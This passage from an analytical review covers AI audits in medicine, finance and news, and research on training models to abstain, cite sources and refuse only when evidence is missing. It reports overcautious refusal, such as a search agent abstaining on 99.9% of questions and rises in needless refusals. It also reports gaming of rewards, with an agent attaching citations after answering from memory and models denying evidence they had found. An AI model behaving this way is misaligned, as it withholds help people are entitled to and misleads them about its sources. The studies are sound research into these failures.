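In more than 80 per cent of the severe errors, the system left out an action that the patient needed. In the rest, it gave wrong advice. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had reacted severely to an infusion of the cancer drug nivolumab but wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 cancelled the next dose and referred her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly recommended another infusion at a slower rate, with protective medicines, although it properly recommended warning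 her about the high risk of a worse reaction.

The omission rate depends partly on how the answers were graded. A language model compared each answer with the physicians' list and often marked an action as missing when the answer only implied it. Its grades agreed with physicians' grades about as well as physicians agreed with one another. Many omissions involved counselling and follow-up, which the models may not have treated as part of the question. A prompt that asked for complete recommendations improved the general-purpose models' answers, so these models had left out some advice they could give.

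The default length and style of answers may therefore cause harm. Post-training influences both, but Wu and colleagues did not compare models before and after it. They also did not measure how confident the answers sounded or how often the systems abstained.

Having a doctor check the answer may not solve the problem. In a randomised study, 101 generalist physicians each worked through six cases, some with access to GPT-5.4. Those with access wrote better plans, but they often left out good recommendations the model had made. If they had included all of its recommendations, their plans would have scored higher than both the plans they actually wrote and the model's.

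### Disappearing medical disclaimers

Models have largely stopped reminding users that they are not doctors. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put each of 500 medical questions three times to models released between 2022 and 2025. They counted explicit statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. The share of answers with a disclaimer fell from 26.3 per cent for the only 2022 model to an average of 0.97 per cent for the 2025 models.

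The average for each year depends on which models it includes, but the rate also fell within each of these companies:

| Company | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3.5 Turbo (2022): 26.3% | GPT-4.5 (2025): 0% |
| xAI | Grok Beta (2023): 6% | Grok 3 (2025): 0% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Flash (2024): 57.2% | Gemini 2.0 Flash (2025): 2.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus (2024): 7.3% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025): 1.8% |

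Sharma and colleagues ran all the tests between February and April 2025 with the same questions, so changes in the questions can't explain the decline in disclaimers. The cause could be that raters preferred answers without disclaimers, a decision by the developers, or both. They say they cannot attribute the decline to a particular design change.

In a related test with medical images, the more accurate models tended to use fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64). The old disclaimers were a poor guide to risk. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 81 per cent of its answers about mental health but to only 0.3 per cent of those about the safety of medicines and their interactions, even though some drug combinations are dangerous.

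The study counted only disclaimers of this kind and left out expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure this limit applies below 50 kg", which show the user what to check. A disclaimer such as "I am not a doctor" applies equally to right and wrong answers.

### Financial questions and strict grading

Saturn's *Artificial Authority* (2026) reports that popular AI models made mistakes in 57 per cent of answers to financial questions. Saturn sells AI software to financial advice firms, so it benefits if people distrust general chatbots. It tested 18 models on 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, tax, mortgages and debt, asking each question five times. The main result excludes one retired model.

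In the study described in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026), an answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline. An answer with four correct points out of five therefore failed, just like one that was entirely wrong.

| Kind of failure | Share of failures | Approximate share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing figure, limit or deadline | 18.4% | 10% |
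| Incomplete in some other way | 37.1% | 21% |
| Invented rule | 6.1% | 3% |
| Outdated rule | 2.3% | 1% |

The last column multiplies each share by the 57 per cent failure rate. More than half of the failures were incomplete answers, and about one in twelve were invented or outdated rules, so "wrong 57 per cent of the time" gives a misleading picture of the typical mistake. An answer that leaves out a deadline can still be expensive, and three invented rules per hundred answers is a lot for a service that people use to plan their retirement.

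Accuracy averaged 54 per cent on easy questions about general financial knowledge and 12 per cent on hard ones that combined several tax rules with exact figures. The best model, Claude Opus 5, passed 61 per cent of the time overall but only 33 per cent on the hard questions. Free models failed 63 per cent of the time and paid ones 49 per cent, so people who can't afford an adviser are also likely to get worse answers.

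According to Saturn, wrong answers had the same authoritative tone as right ones. If so, users can't tell from the tone which answers to check. This fits the overconfidence found in chat models, but it doesn't show that a confident tone made the answers less accurate.

The same kind of advice can be rated much more favorably under a different standard. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* describes research that looked at the general direction of the advice. AI encouraged people to save more, diversify their investments and take less risk as they aged, though it often failed to adjust to shocks such as unemployment. Advice could be sensible by this standard and still fail Saturn's test because it left out a tax limit.

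### Fewer refusals and more false news

The audits of law, medicine and finance did not track models' refusal rates over time. Two audits of news did, and they reached different conclusions about how accuracy changed as refusals fell.

NewsGuard (2025), a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten leading chatbots on false claims about topics in the news and compared the results for August 2024 and August 2025.

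| Response | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Debunked the claim | 51% | 65% |
| Repeated the claim | 18% | 35% |
| Did not answer | 31% | 0% |
| Repeated the claim or did not answer | 49% | 35% |

The rate of false information nearly doubled, as NewsGuard reported in its headline, but the chatbots also debunked more claims, and the combined rate of falsehoods and non-answers fell. Some of the rise in falsehoods comes from answering more questions, but the share of answers that repeated a falsehood also rose, from 26 per cent (18 ÷ 69) to 35 per cent.

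Whether the change was an improvement depends on how much harm an error does. For every 100 questions, the chatbots gave 14 more good answers and 17 more bad ones than in 2024. Under the same scoring rule, the two years score equally if the penalty for repeating a falsehood is about 0.8 points (14 ÷ 17), and the 2024 chatbots score higher if it is larger. For a question about a dangerous dose, the penalty should be far larger, and the older, more cautious behaviour would score much higher.

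The second audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), comes from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters graded 2,709 answers that the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave in 14 languages in May and June 2025. They found at least one significant problem in 45 per cent of the answers.

Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31 per cent of answers, compared with 20 per cent for accuracy problems. A sourcing problem could be a missing source, a claim that the cited page did not support, or a source that the reader couldn't verify. Gemini had sourcing problems in 72 per cent of its answers, and the other three assistants had them in 15 to 24 per cent. The prompts asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which may have caused some of the errors. The broadcasters also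 have an interest in how AI companies use and credit their work.

Some of the errors concerned the law. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, but the law neither prohibits nor explicitly permits it. Gemini stated that buying disposable vapes in Britain would become illegal, but the new law banned selling and supplying them. Direct quotations had significant errors in 12 per cent of the answers that contained one.

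The assistants refused 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5 per cent, down from 3 per cent in the BBC's first study in December 2024. Over the same period, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's own results fell from 51 to 37 per cent, and the share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 per cent. Fewer refusals therefore don't always come with more errors. The drop in refusals was also too small to have had much effect on the overall error rate.

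Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 2025 figures in July 2026, when the EBU was asking for enforceable rules on the accuracy of AI-generated news.

### Chatbots compared with search engines

Error rates are hard to judge without knowing how well people would do with other tools. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, published in August 2026, compared chatbots with ordinary web search. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China, Iran or their allies, and wrote two questions about each: a neutral one and one that assumed the story was true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

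Six chatbots with web access were given the 30 questions in July 2026. On average, they correctly debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. They were less likely than the search engines to leave a false story completely unchallenged. The AI summaries at the top of search results failed more often than the ordinary links below them.

The standard for search engines was generous, because a page of results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, even if a user might never have clicked on it. The chatbots still had a lower failure rate, which is a good result for them, though 30 questions is a small sample. Google objected that such questions are rare and that some of the "failed" answers contained useful context.

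NPR also recorded answers that mixed truth and falsehood. Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France and attributed it to a magazine that had never published it. It did not mention until the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation, and NPR did not count this as a successful debunking. The position of a caveat also matters for regulated content, because a reader may act on the first sentence without reaching the exception.

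The difference between the three-quarters figure and NewsGuard's 65 per cent from 2025 may not reflect an improvement in chatbots, because the 2026 test covered fewer chatbots and only stories linked to foreign states, and it used a different grading method.

### Why audits cannot isolate post-training

Web search alone could explain NewsGuard's results. In 2024 some chatbots declined to answer because the events were more recent than their training data. Web search removed that reason to decline, but it also exposed the chatbots to unreliable pages. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) attributes the rise in repeated falsehoods to these pages. The rates of refusal and repeated falsehoods could both have changed even if post-training had rewarded exactly the same answers in both years.

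Post-training may still have contributed, since it can teach a model when to search, which sources to trust and whether to answer when the results are poor. NewsGuard tested complete products, so its figures combine these effects. Separating them would require running the 2025 models with search switched off, or the 2024 models with search switched on.

Errors can also come from the search results. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots, covered six BBC regional services, only one of which publishes in English. Yet nine of the ten sites the chatbots cited most were mainly in English. A chatbot that answers a question about Czech law from a foreign summary might get it wrong even if it reports that summary faithfully.

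The products changed between audits as well. The BBC's first study used the enterprise version of ChatGPT and the paid versions of Copilot and Perplexity, while its second used the free versions. The improvement it measured might have been larger with the same versions, or might have had a different cause. Companies also change the models and their instructions without announcing it, so a product with the same name may behave differently six months later.

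A refusal rate can depend as much on the choice of questions as on the model. Copilot seems to have declined almost nothing in the EBU study, which recorded 17 refusals, but it declined more questions than it answered in Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News*, where the tools had to identify news articles. ChatGPT never declined in that test, although it misidentified 134 of 200 articles and signalled doubt only 15 times. Copilot's refusal rate on news questions would therefore be a poor guide to how often it declines questions about medicines or tax.

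Even the disclaimer study, which kept the questions and the testing period fixed, compared models that differed in size, pretraining data and every stage of post-training. None of the audits compared versions of one model from successive training stages, which Zahraei and colleagues did with Tülu 3 and Olmo 3.

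## Training refusal and source fidelity together when documents are supplied

Supplying the right document can prevent many errors, as Gracia's test with labelled legal texts showed. But a search often returns documents that contradict each other or lack the needed fact. A reliable assistant has to abstain in those cases and answer accurately when the documents are good enough. Several research groups have tried to train both behaviours at once. They use "refusal" to mean abstaining for lack of evidence.

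### How models fail with flawed documents

In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) took questions that leading models could answer and damaged either the question or the documents. The six kinds of damage include a missing fact, a contradiction and an ambiguous question. In one example, they changed a question about when the East India Company took control of India to ask about "the company", and added a sentence about its Dutch rival to the text. The model should still answer if the damage is slight. If the damage is moderate or severe, it should decline and correctly identify which of six reasons applies.

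With a single document, Claude 4 Sonnet did best, giving the right reason for refusing in 73.0 per cent of cases. With several documents, its score fell to 36.1 per cent, and the best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4 per cent. The scoring is strict, because a model that declines for the wrong reason counts as wrong even though it has not misled anyone.

Answering when a necessary fact is missing is more dangerous, and the models did so on average in 11.5 per cent of cases with one document and 56.9 per cent with several. Related documents probably make a gap harder to notice. For example, a search for a reporting deadline can easily return ten texts about the relevant duty, none of which gives the date.

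Caution alone does not solve the problem. On the single-document set, GPT-4o answered only 4.3 per cent of the questions it should have refused, but it refused over 60 per cent of those it could have answered. Models that missed fewer necessary refusals tended to make more unnecessary ones (a correlation of −0.78). All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

Muhamed and colleagues conclude that training can improve refusal, partly because the DPO versions of the OLMo 2 models beat the SFT versions. But the average gain was only 2.8 percentage points, and nearly all of it came from one of the four model sizes. Experiments that reward refusal directly provide better evidence.

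### Separate rewards for answers, citations and refusals

Sim, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Training Grounded LLMs with Verifiable Rewards*, developed a method called Ground-GRPO. It builds on GRPO, the reinforcement learning method described earlier. The model receives a question with documents and must write either short statements with citations or a standard refusal. It can earn:

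- 0.5 points for a statement that contains an expected answer;
- another 0.5 if the documents cited for that statement support it, or −0.5 if they do not;
- 0.5 for attempting an answerable question, or up to 1 for refusing an unanswerable one.

A response with one statement therefore earns these totals, on top of the 2 points that any correctly formatted response receives:

| Response | Documents contain the answer | Documents lack the answer |
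|---|---|---|
| Right answer, right citation | 1.5 | Not possible |
| Right answer, wrong citation | 0.5 | Not possible |
| Wrong answer | 0.5 | 0 |
| Standard refusal | 0 | About 1 |

A right answer with a wrong citation gets no more reward than a wrong answer, which is a strong incentive to cite properly. The incentive to refuse is weaker. If a model always answers correctly when the documents support an answer, answering has the higher expected reward whenever the model's estimated probability of such support is above 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the expected rewards for answering (0.4 × 1.5) and refusing (0.6 × 1) are equal. Penalising unsupported answers, as in the scoring rule described earlier, would raise this threshold.

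Sim and colleagues train the model in two stages. In the first, it is trained on 300 answerable questions and rewarded only for answers, citations and format. The second stage uses 3,000 questions, half of them unanswerable, and adds a reward for refusing correctly. They split the training because the model has to learn to judge whether the documents suffice, find the answer and cite it. If it starts learning all three together, the total reward doesn't reliably show which task went wrong.

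The next table shows the effect on a version of Qwen3 8B that reasons before answering. The test questions come from ExpertQA, which was not used in training. All scores run from 0 to 100, and the refusal score is the average of the F1 scores for refusing and for answering.

| Training | Questions answered | Answer score | Refusal score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6% | 40.3 | 43.7 | 42.7 |
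| First stage only | 99.4% | 36.7 | 25.9 | 50.8 |
| Second stage only | 80.8% | 38.9 | 45.6 | 49.0 |
| Both stages | 52.7% | 39.6 | 60.9 | 57.1 |

The first stage alone taught the model to answer almost every question. After both stages, it refused and cited much better than after either one alone, and its answers were almost as accurate as before training. It still answered too often, since only about 31 per cent of the questions were answerable, a share inferred from the refusal score of another model that answered every question. Across three models and three other test sets, using both stages gave better results than the second stage alone in seven of nine comparisons.

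### Gains and losses by task

Sim and colleagues also applied Ground-GRPO to models already trained on GPT-4's answers with SFT. The results for Qwen3 8B, this time without reasoning, depend on the kind of answer the task needs.

| Task | Answer score | Refusal score | Citation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short factual answers (ASQA) | 63.9 → 52.4 | 66.4 → 66.9 | 80.7 → 89.3 |
| Lists (QAMPARI) | 56.6 → 44.0 | 75.0 → 67.5 | 50.9 → 40.8 |
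| Long explanations (ELI5) | 25.8 → 25.2 | 64.3 → 64.0 | 38.7 → 53.4 |
| Experts' questions (ExpertQA) | 33.0 → 29.1 | 68.4 → 71.4 | 58.9 → 67.0 |

Citations improved on three of the four tasks, but answer scores fell on all of them. Sim and colleagues suggest two reasons. The tests for short answers and lists require an exact match, so a correct answer can be marked wrong for a small difference in wording. The strict reward may also have taught the model to give only the one or two answers it was surest of, even when the documents contained more. This would be a serious fault in regulated content, where a reader given two of a rule's five exemptions, with perfect citations, may conclude that there are only two.

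The same rewards can also turn a model that refuses too often into one that answers too often. Before training, the standard chat version of Llama 3.1 8B answered between 1 and 4 per cent of the questions in the three main test sets. After Ground-GRPO it answered all of them, including every unanswerable one. Models that reason before answering improved by an average of 11.5 points on the combined score, compared with 7.0 for standard chat models. But they still sometimes found the evidence while reasoning and then claimed in the final answer that there was none.

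### Unanswerable questions that look answerable

The training documents matter as much as the reward. If the wrong passages are unrelated to the question, as in the study by Maniyar and colleagues, a model can learn to refuse just by noticing a change of subject. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, made the task harder by building their examples from search results:

1. They started from questions with known supporting passages.
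2. For each question, they collected passages in five ways, including keyword search, search by meaning and random choice.
3. For half the examples, they made sure that the supporting passages were present.
4. For the other half, they removed the supporting passages and put other distracting ones in their place.

The model must first mark the documents as sufficient or insufficient. If it marks them as sufficient, it quotes the evidence and answers. Its reward depends on passing each step:

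- 0 for the wrong format;
- 0.5 for the right format but the wrong decision about the documents;
- 1.5 for correctly marking the documents as insufficient;
- 1.5 for correctly marking them as sufficient, plus a bonus that grows with the similarity of the quoted evidence and the answer to the expected ones.

A model gets no extra credit for answering correctly from memory when the documents are insufficient. However, it may add a guess after marking the documents "insufficient", and Zhao, Zhu and colleagues still count this as abstaining. Their figures therefore measure how often the model warned the user, which is less demanding than withholding an answer.

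| Model and test | Answerable questions answered correctly | Unanswerable questions marked as such |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, scientific papers | 78.8% → 74.3% | 42.2% → 74.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, Wikipedia | 89.5% → 91.6% | 60.8% → 66.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, scientific papers | 70.6% → 70.1% | 30.7% → 74.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Wikipedia | 27.4% → 88.9% | 89.2% → 44.6% |

In the two tests on scientific papers, abstention improved greatly while correct answers fell slightly. On Wikipedia, Qwen improved on both measures, but Llama's results are less encouraging. Llama started out too cautious and became much more useful, but then failed to abstain on more than half of the unanswerable questions. This result only partly supports Zhao, Zhu and colleagues' claim that the method works across different models.

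Earlier methods leaned more heavily towards either answering or refusing. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with ARENA, whose reward did not account for missing evidence, marked none of the unanswerable Wikipedia questions as unanswerable. Qwen3 4B trained on Trust-Align, a set of preference pairs about grounded answers, declined 96.6 per cent of the unanswerable questions but correctly answered only 11.5 per cent of the answerable ones.

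One variant of GRACE shows why developers need to check the evidence separately from the answer. Its reward required the evidence and the answer to match exactly, instead of giving credit for partial overlap. The model's accuracy on answerable Wikipedia questions barely changed, at 92.6 per cent compared with 91.6 under partial credit, but the overlap between its quoted evidence and the expected passages fell from 70.4 to 21.8 per cent. A developer who checked only the answers might have chosen the version that quoted its sources badly. These results come from single training runs, and the Wikipedia test had 500 questions, so small differences may be due to chance.

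### Refusing as the easy way out

Rajapakse and de Rijke (2026), in *Reward Shaping for Robust Refusal in Small Language Models*, found that a model can become better at refusing and also refuse far too often. They trained Llama 3.2 3B on questions that need facts from several documents. Some examples had only the right documents, some had irrelevant ones mixed in, and some had the right documents replaced. The reward had four main parts:

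- a bonus for the right answer or a right refusal, and an equal penalty for anything else, which rose from 3 to 7 points during training;
- a relevance score, which is positive only if a ranking model finds the written reasoning more relevant to the question than any single document;
- a general reward model's score for qualities such as fluency and helpfulness;
- 1 point for the required format, or −1 without it.

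They also trained a version without the relevance score. The table averages four test sets, two of them biomedical.

| Training | Refused when evidence was missing | Correct answers when evidence was present | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7% | 43.1% | 9.9% |
| Without the relevance score | 94.6% | 48.5% | 35.9% |
| Full reward | 90.3% | 54.4% | 28.2% |

The relevance score helped, but needless refusals still nearly tripled. With irrelevant documents mixed in, they rose from 17.0 to 36.3 per cent.

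The equal bonus and penalty may explain this. The untrained model answered only about 43 per cent of answerable questions correctly. If m is the chance that the evidence is missing, refusing is right with probability m and answering is right with probability (1 − m) × 0.43. Refusing therefore has the higher expected reward once m exceeds about 30 per cent, even if the evidence is more likely to be present than missing. A model that is poor at answering can thus earn more reward by refusing questions that a better model would attempt.

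Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on what the refusals replace. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions answered yes, no or maybe, needless refusals rose from 10.8 to 31.6 per cent, while correct answers stayed at 46 per cent of all questions, so accuracy on the questions the model attempted rose from roughly 52 to 68 per cent. On balance, the extra refusals replaced wrong answers, which many medical users would welcome.

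*To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in an agent that runs its own searches. The agent received 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.05 for abstaining. It had no earlier training in search, and it ended up abstaining on 99.9 per cent of questions.

Under the scoring rule, abstaining has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is below 5 per cent. GRPO can distort this incentive because it compares rewards within a group of attempts and divides the differences by the group's spread. If an agent gives seven wrong answers in eight attempts at a question and abstains once, the abstention gets the same boost as if its reward had been 1 point. On hard questions, where most attempts fail, even a tiny reward for abstaining can therefore have a large effect.

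Zhang and colleagues avoid the collapse by setting the reward separately for each question:

reward for abstaining = 1 − p^γ

Here p is the agent's earlier success rate on that question, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that encourages it to try. With γ at 0.2, the agent earns about 0.45 points for abstaining on a question it gets right 5 per cent of the time, but only 0.02 on one it gets right 90 per cent of the time. The reward also falls when the agent abstains more often than expected. For an agent that had already learned from worked examples how to search, training with this reward raised accuracy on attempted questions from 55.9 to 66.2 per cent, but the share of all questions answered correctly fell from 55.2 to 52.9 per cent.

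Zhang and colleagues object to training ability first and abstention later because they think it damages the original ability, but Sim and colleagues found that a similar order worked better. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Sim and colleagues' method, Ground-GRPO, keeps rewarding answers and citations in its second stage, so the model continues to practise them. Zhang and colleagues' best results also came from the agent that had first learned to search. The two studies suggest teaching a model to answer before teaching it to abstain, and rewarding good answers throughout.

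### Judging the documents before answering

Reinforcement learning is not the only option. Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Judgment*, used SFT on 862 examples to teach four models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, to write out a judgement of the documents before answering. The model works in three steps:

1. It labels each document as supporting an answer, partly supporting one or irrelevant, and notes the key fact.
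2. It classifies how the documents relate. They may agree, complement each other or contain conflicting opinions, outdated information or misinformation.
3. It writes an answer with citations or a fixed refusal sentence.

Of the test's 736 questions, 608 are answerable and 128 are not. The share of correct decisions to answer or refuse is a poor measure here, because a model that answers every question scores 0.826 (608 ÷ 736).

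Refusal F1 avoids this problem by looking only at refusals. Its formula is the same as for citation F1, but precision is now the share of the model's refusals that were necessary, and recall is the share of necessary refusals that it made. These invented models show the difference:

| Behaviour on the 736 questions | Correct decisions | Refusal F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 0.826 | 0 |
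| Refuses everything | 0.174 | 0.296 |
| Makes 2 necessary refusals and no others | 0.829 | 0.031 |
| Makes 100 necessary refusals and 10 needless ones | 0.948 | 0.840 |

The third model answers 126 questions that the documents can't support. It still looks fairly good when judged by correct decisions, but its refusal F1 of 0.031 shows the failure. Qwen2.5 7B had the same refusal F1 before training when the prompt was short.

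Before training, the highest refusal F1 for any model, with any of three prompts, was 0.429; after training, the lowest was 0.826. The trained models correctly chose whether to answer or refuse in 92.7 to 97.6 per cent of cases, compared with about 83 per cent for a model that always answers.

The trained models also kept their behaviour when Mishra and colleagues cut the prompt from 1,965 words to 40. Prompting untrained models worked less well. A prompt that made them take notes on each document produced no correct refusals, and one with worked examples produced 32 to 85 out of 128.

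Some of the improvement may come from how the test was built. All 128 unanswerable questions came from Trust-Align, a published collection that also supplied refusal examples for the training set. Most of the answerable ones used documents from live web searches. A model could have learned partly to recognise the style of Trust-Align's documents, which would not help with a firm's own files.

Refusal F1 also doesn't measure whether the answers are correct. After training, all four models gave the correct answer more often with the longest prompt, but three of the four gave it less often with the shortest, by 3.5 to 7.3 percentage points. The smallest of these losses is close to the study's margin of error. The gain in source fidelity also depended on the prompt. With the shortest prompt, the share of claims with a supporting citation rose from 3–11 per cent to 79–86 per cent, but that prompt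 did not mention the citation format, so low scores before training were to be expected. With the longest prompt, the models already scored 62–85 per cent before training, and the largest model scored slightly worse afterwards.

Writing out the judgement seems to help. With the short prompt, two models trained on the same examples without the judgement did worse on every measure. But outputs with the judgement were about ten times as long.

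### Responses that refuse and answer at once

A high refusal rate can hide answers that the model should have withheld. Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026), in *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, trained three models that accept images and asked them 900 questions that could not be answered from the supplied image. They counted refusals and flagged mixed responses, which contain both refusal language and a real attempt to answer. The mixed rate in this table is the higher of two figures, one with a plain prompt and one with an instruction to refuse when evidence is missing. ORPO, SimPO and DPO are all forms of preference optimisation.

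| Training | InternVL3 2B: refused (mixed) | InternVL3 8B: refused (mixed) | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: refused (mixed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (2.4%) | 34.7% (5.3%) |
| SFT | 87.7% (30.8%) | 90.3% (22.8%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (6.3%) | 31.1% (2.1%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (3.2%) | 38.9% (7.9%) |

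The training that increased refusals most also produced the most mixed responses, up to a third of the total. If someone supplies the invented Dolvarin leaflet, which covers only adults, and asks about a child, a mixed response might be "The leaflet gives no limit for children, but half the adult dose should be fine." A program that searches for refusal phrases could count this as a success, although the user has received a dose that the leaflet doesn't support.

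The reward can discourage a model from attaching a guess to a refusal. Ground-GRPO compares the whole response with the standard refusal, so a refusal with a long guess attached gets no reward for refusing. GRACE's reward does not take the guess into account, so the user has to notice the accompanying warning.

It is also unclear how often the trained models refused answerable questions. None of them refused a request to describe an image, but such requests are easy to recognise as answerable. Suresh and colleagues did not include answerable questions that resembled the unanswerable ones, where needless refusals would be most likely.

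### Gaming a reward for faithfulness

Training that mainly rewards correct answers can make a model less faithful to its sources. In *MedAgent-R1*, Chen, Zhang and Cai (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter medical agent that searches clinical guidelines, medicine information and research abstracts. When they added reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct final answers, accuracy rose from 69.6 to 74.6 per cent, but the share of claims without a supporting citation rose from 16.5 to 31.8 per cent. The agent had learned to answer from memory and attach sources afterwards. To illustrate the problem, Chen and colleagues describe an agent that recommends the right heart medicine but cites a 38 per cent reduction in events when the trial found 14 per cent.

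Their remedy gives credit for a correct answer only if every claim in the explanation has a supporting citation:

reward = (correct answer × gate) + 0.2 × search relevance + 0.5 × faithfulness − 0.1 × (searches ÷ 8)

A separate model estimates how well each cited source supports a claim, from 0 to 1, and the claim gets the score of its highest-scoring source. If all the claims score above 0.7, the gate is 1 and faithfulness is the average of their scores. Otherwise, the gate is 0 and faithfulness is −0.5.

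For example, suppose an agent runs two relevant searches, answers correctly and makes two claims that score 0.9 and 0.8. Its reward is 1 + 0.2 + 0.425 − 0.025 = 1.6. If the second claim is invented and scores only 0.3, the reward drops to 0 + 0.2 − 0.25 − 0.025 = −0.075, even though the answer is still correct and the first claim still scores 0.9.

With this reward, unsupported claims fell to 4.7 per cent and accuracy was 75.1 per cent. Two doctors checked 300 cited claims and found a similar difference between the agents. With a reward for faithfulness but no gate, 12.8 per cent of claims were unsupported.

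Because only the best source counts, an agent could exploit the reward by running many searches and attaching many sources to each claim in case one supports it. The last term in the formula discourages this over-retrieval by penalising each search. Removing the term raised unsupported claims only slightly, from 4.7 to 5.8 per cent. Over-retrieval may not have been a serious problem for this agent, or the penalty, at most 0.1 points, may have been too small to matter. A penalty for unnecessary citations would target the behaviour more directly.

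### Which studies measured presentation

| Study | Refusal | Source fidelity | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim and colleagues | Measured | Citations | Not measured |
| Zhao, Zhu and colleagues | Measured as a warning | Quoted evidence | Not measured |
| Rajapakse and de Rijke | Measured | Not measured directly | Rewarded, but no results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measured | Not a main result | Not measured |
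| Mishra and colleagues | Measured | Supported and cited claims | Fit between the answer and the type of conflict |
| Suresh and colleagues | Measured | Not measured | Mixed responses only |
| Chen and colleagues | Not measured | Supported and cited claims | Communication and overclaiming |

None of these training studies measured refusal, source fidelity and the user's experience of the answer together. Rajapakse and de Rijke came close, because their reward included a model that scores fluency and helpfulness, but they did not report whether the answers became more fluent or whether that part of the reward affected refusals. Mishra and colleagues checked whether an answer suited the evidence, for instance whether it corrected outdated information instead of presenting it as one of two opinions. Suitability improved in seven of eight comparisons, but the judge models' ratings of it agreed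 only moderately with those of human reviewers.

Chen and colleagues provide the best evidence that presentation and source fidelity can improve together. A judge model scored the agent's replies to 1,000 patient consultations from 0 to 100. Communication scored 57.2 after SFT, 55.1 after training without the faithfulness reward and 62.8 with it. Safety scored 50.5, 51.3 and 64.5 in the same order. In a separate test of overclaiming, where a higher score means less of it, the scores were 3.1, 3.0 and 4.4 out of 5. The judge therefore rated the faithful answers as clearer and less exaggerated.

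The same agent had no training in when to abstain. When the researchers replaced all its search results with a note that no relevant information had been found, it still answered 54.6 per cent of the questions correctly. Those answers must have come from memory or from guessing among the fixed answer options.

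## Training abstention, policy refusal and manner of answering together

A chat model that has no search tool, or whose search finds nothing useful, must answer from its own knowledge or abstain. Developers can train this choice by using the scoring rule from the theory as a reward, so that errors are penalized more than abstentions. Several experiments show that this reduces errors, though the model usually answers fewer questions. The effects on length, tone and policy refusal are less clear.

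### Three reward values instead of two

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two chat models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several attempts at the same question. A correct answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0 and a wrong answer earned −1. For comparison, they also used a binary reward, which gave −1 to everything except a correct answer.

The two rewards differ most on questions the model can't answer. If it abstains in some attempts and guesses wrong in the others, every attempt scores −1 under the binary reward, so GRPO has nothing to reinforce. Under the three-valued reward, abstentions score 0, which is above the group's average, so they become more likely. If most attempts are correct, the average is above 0 and abstention becomes less likely.

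This table averages four sets of factual questions, which the models answered without documents.

| Model and training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, of questions attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, three values | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
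| Qwen2.5 7B, none | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SFT on correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, binary reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, three values | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 59% |

For every 100 questions, the three-value Llama model gave about 6 fewer correct answers and 43 fewer wrong ones than the binary model. Most people seeking medical or legal advice would accept that trade-off.

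The experiment also included a standard RLHF baseline, whose effect on accuracy varied with the model and with whether the prompt contained documents. Without documents, RLHF cut Llama's share of correct answers from 32.1 to 20.7 per cent and hardly changed Qwen's. With documents, it raised the share for both models.

The three-value model rarely abstained on school mathematics, a subject that it was already good at and that was not part of the training. It abstained on 2.7 per cent of problems and got 84.6 per cent right, compared with 83.0 per cent before training. An SFT version, which had learned to write "I don't know" for questions that it failed in all of 256 attempts, abstained on 91.3 per cent of the same problems.

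Wei and colleagues also tried rewards of −0.5 and 0.5 for abstaining. If p is the chance of being right, answering scores 2p − 1 points on average, so each reward sets a different confidence above which answering scores better than abstaining. The results are for Llama on one question set, with documents supplied. The last two columns apply different penalties for errors to the same results.

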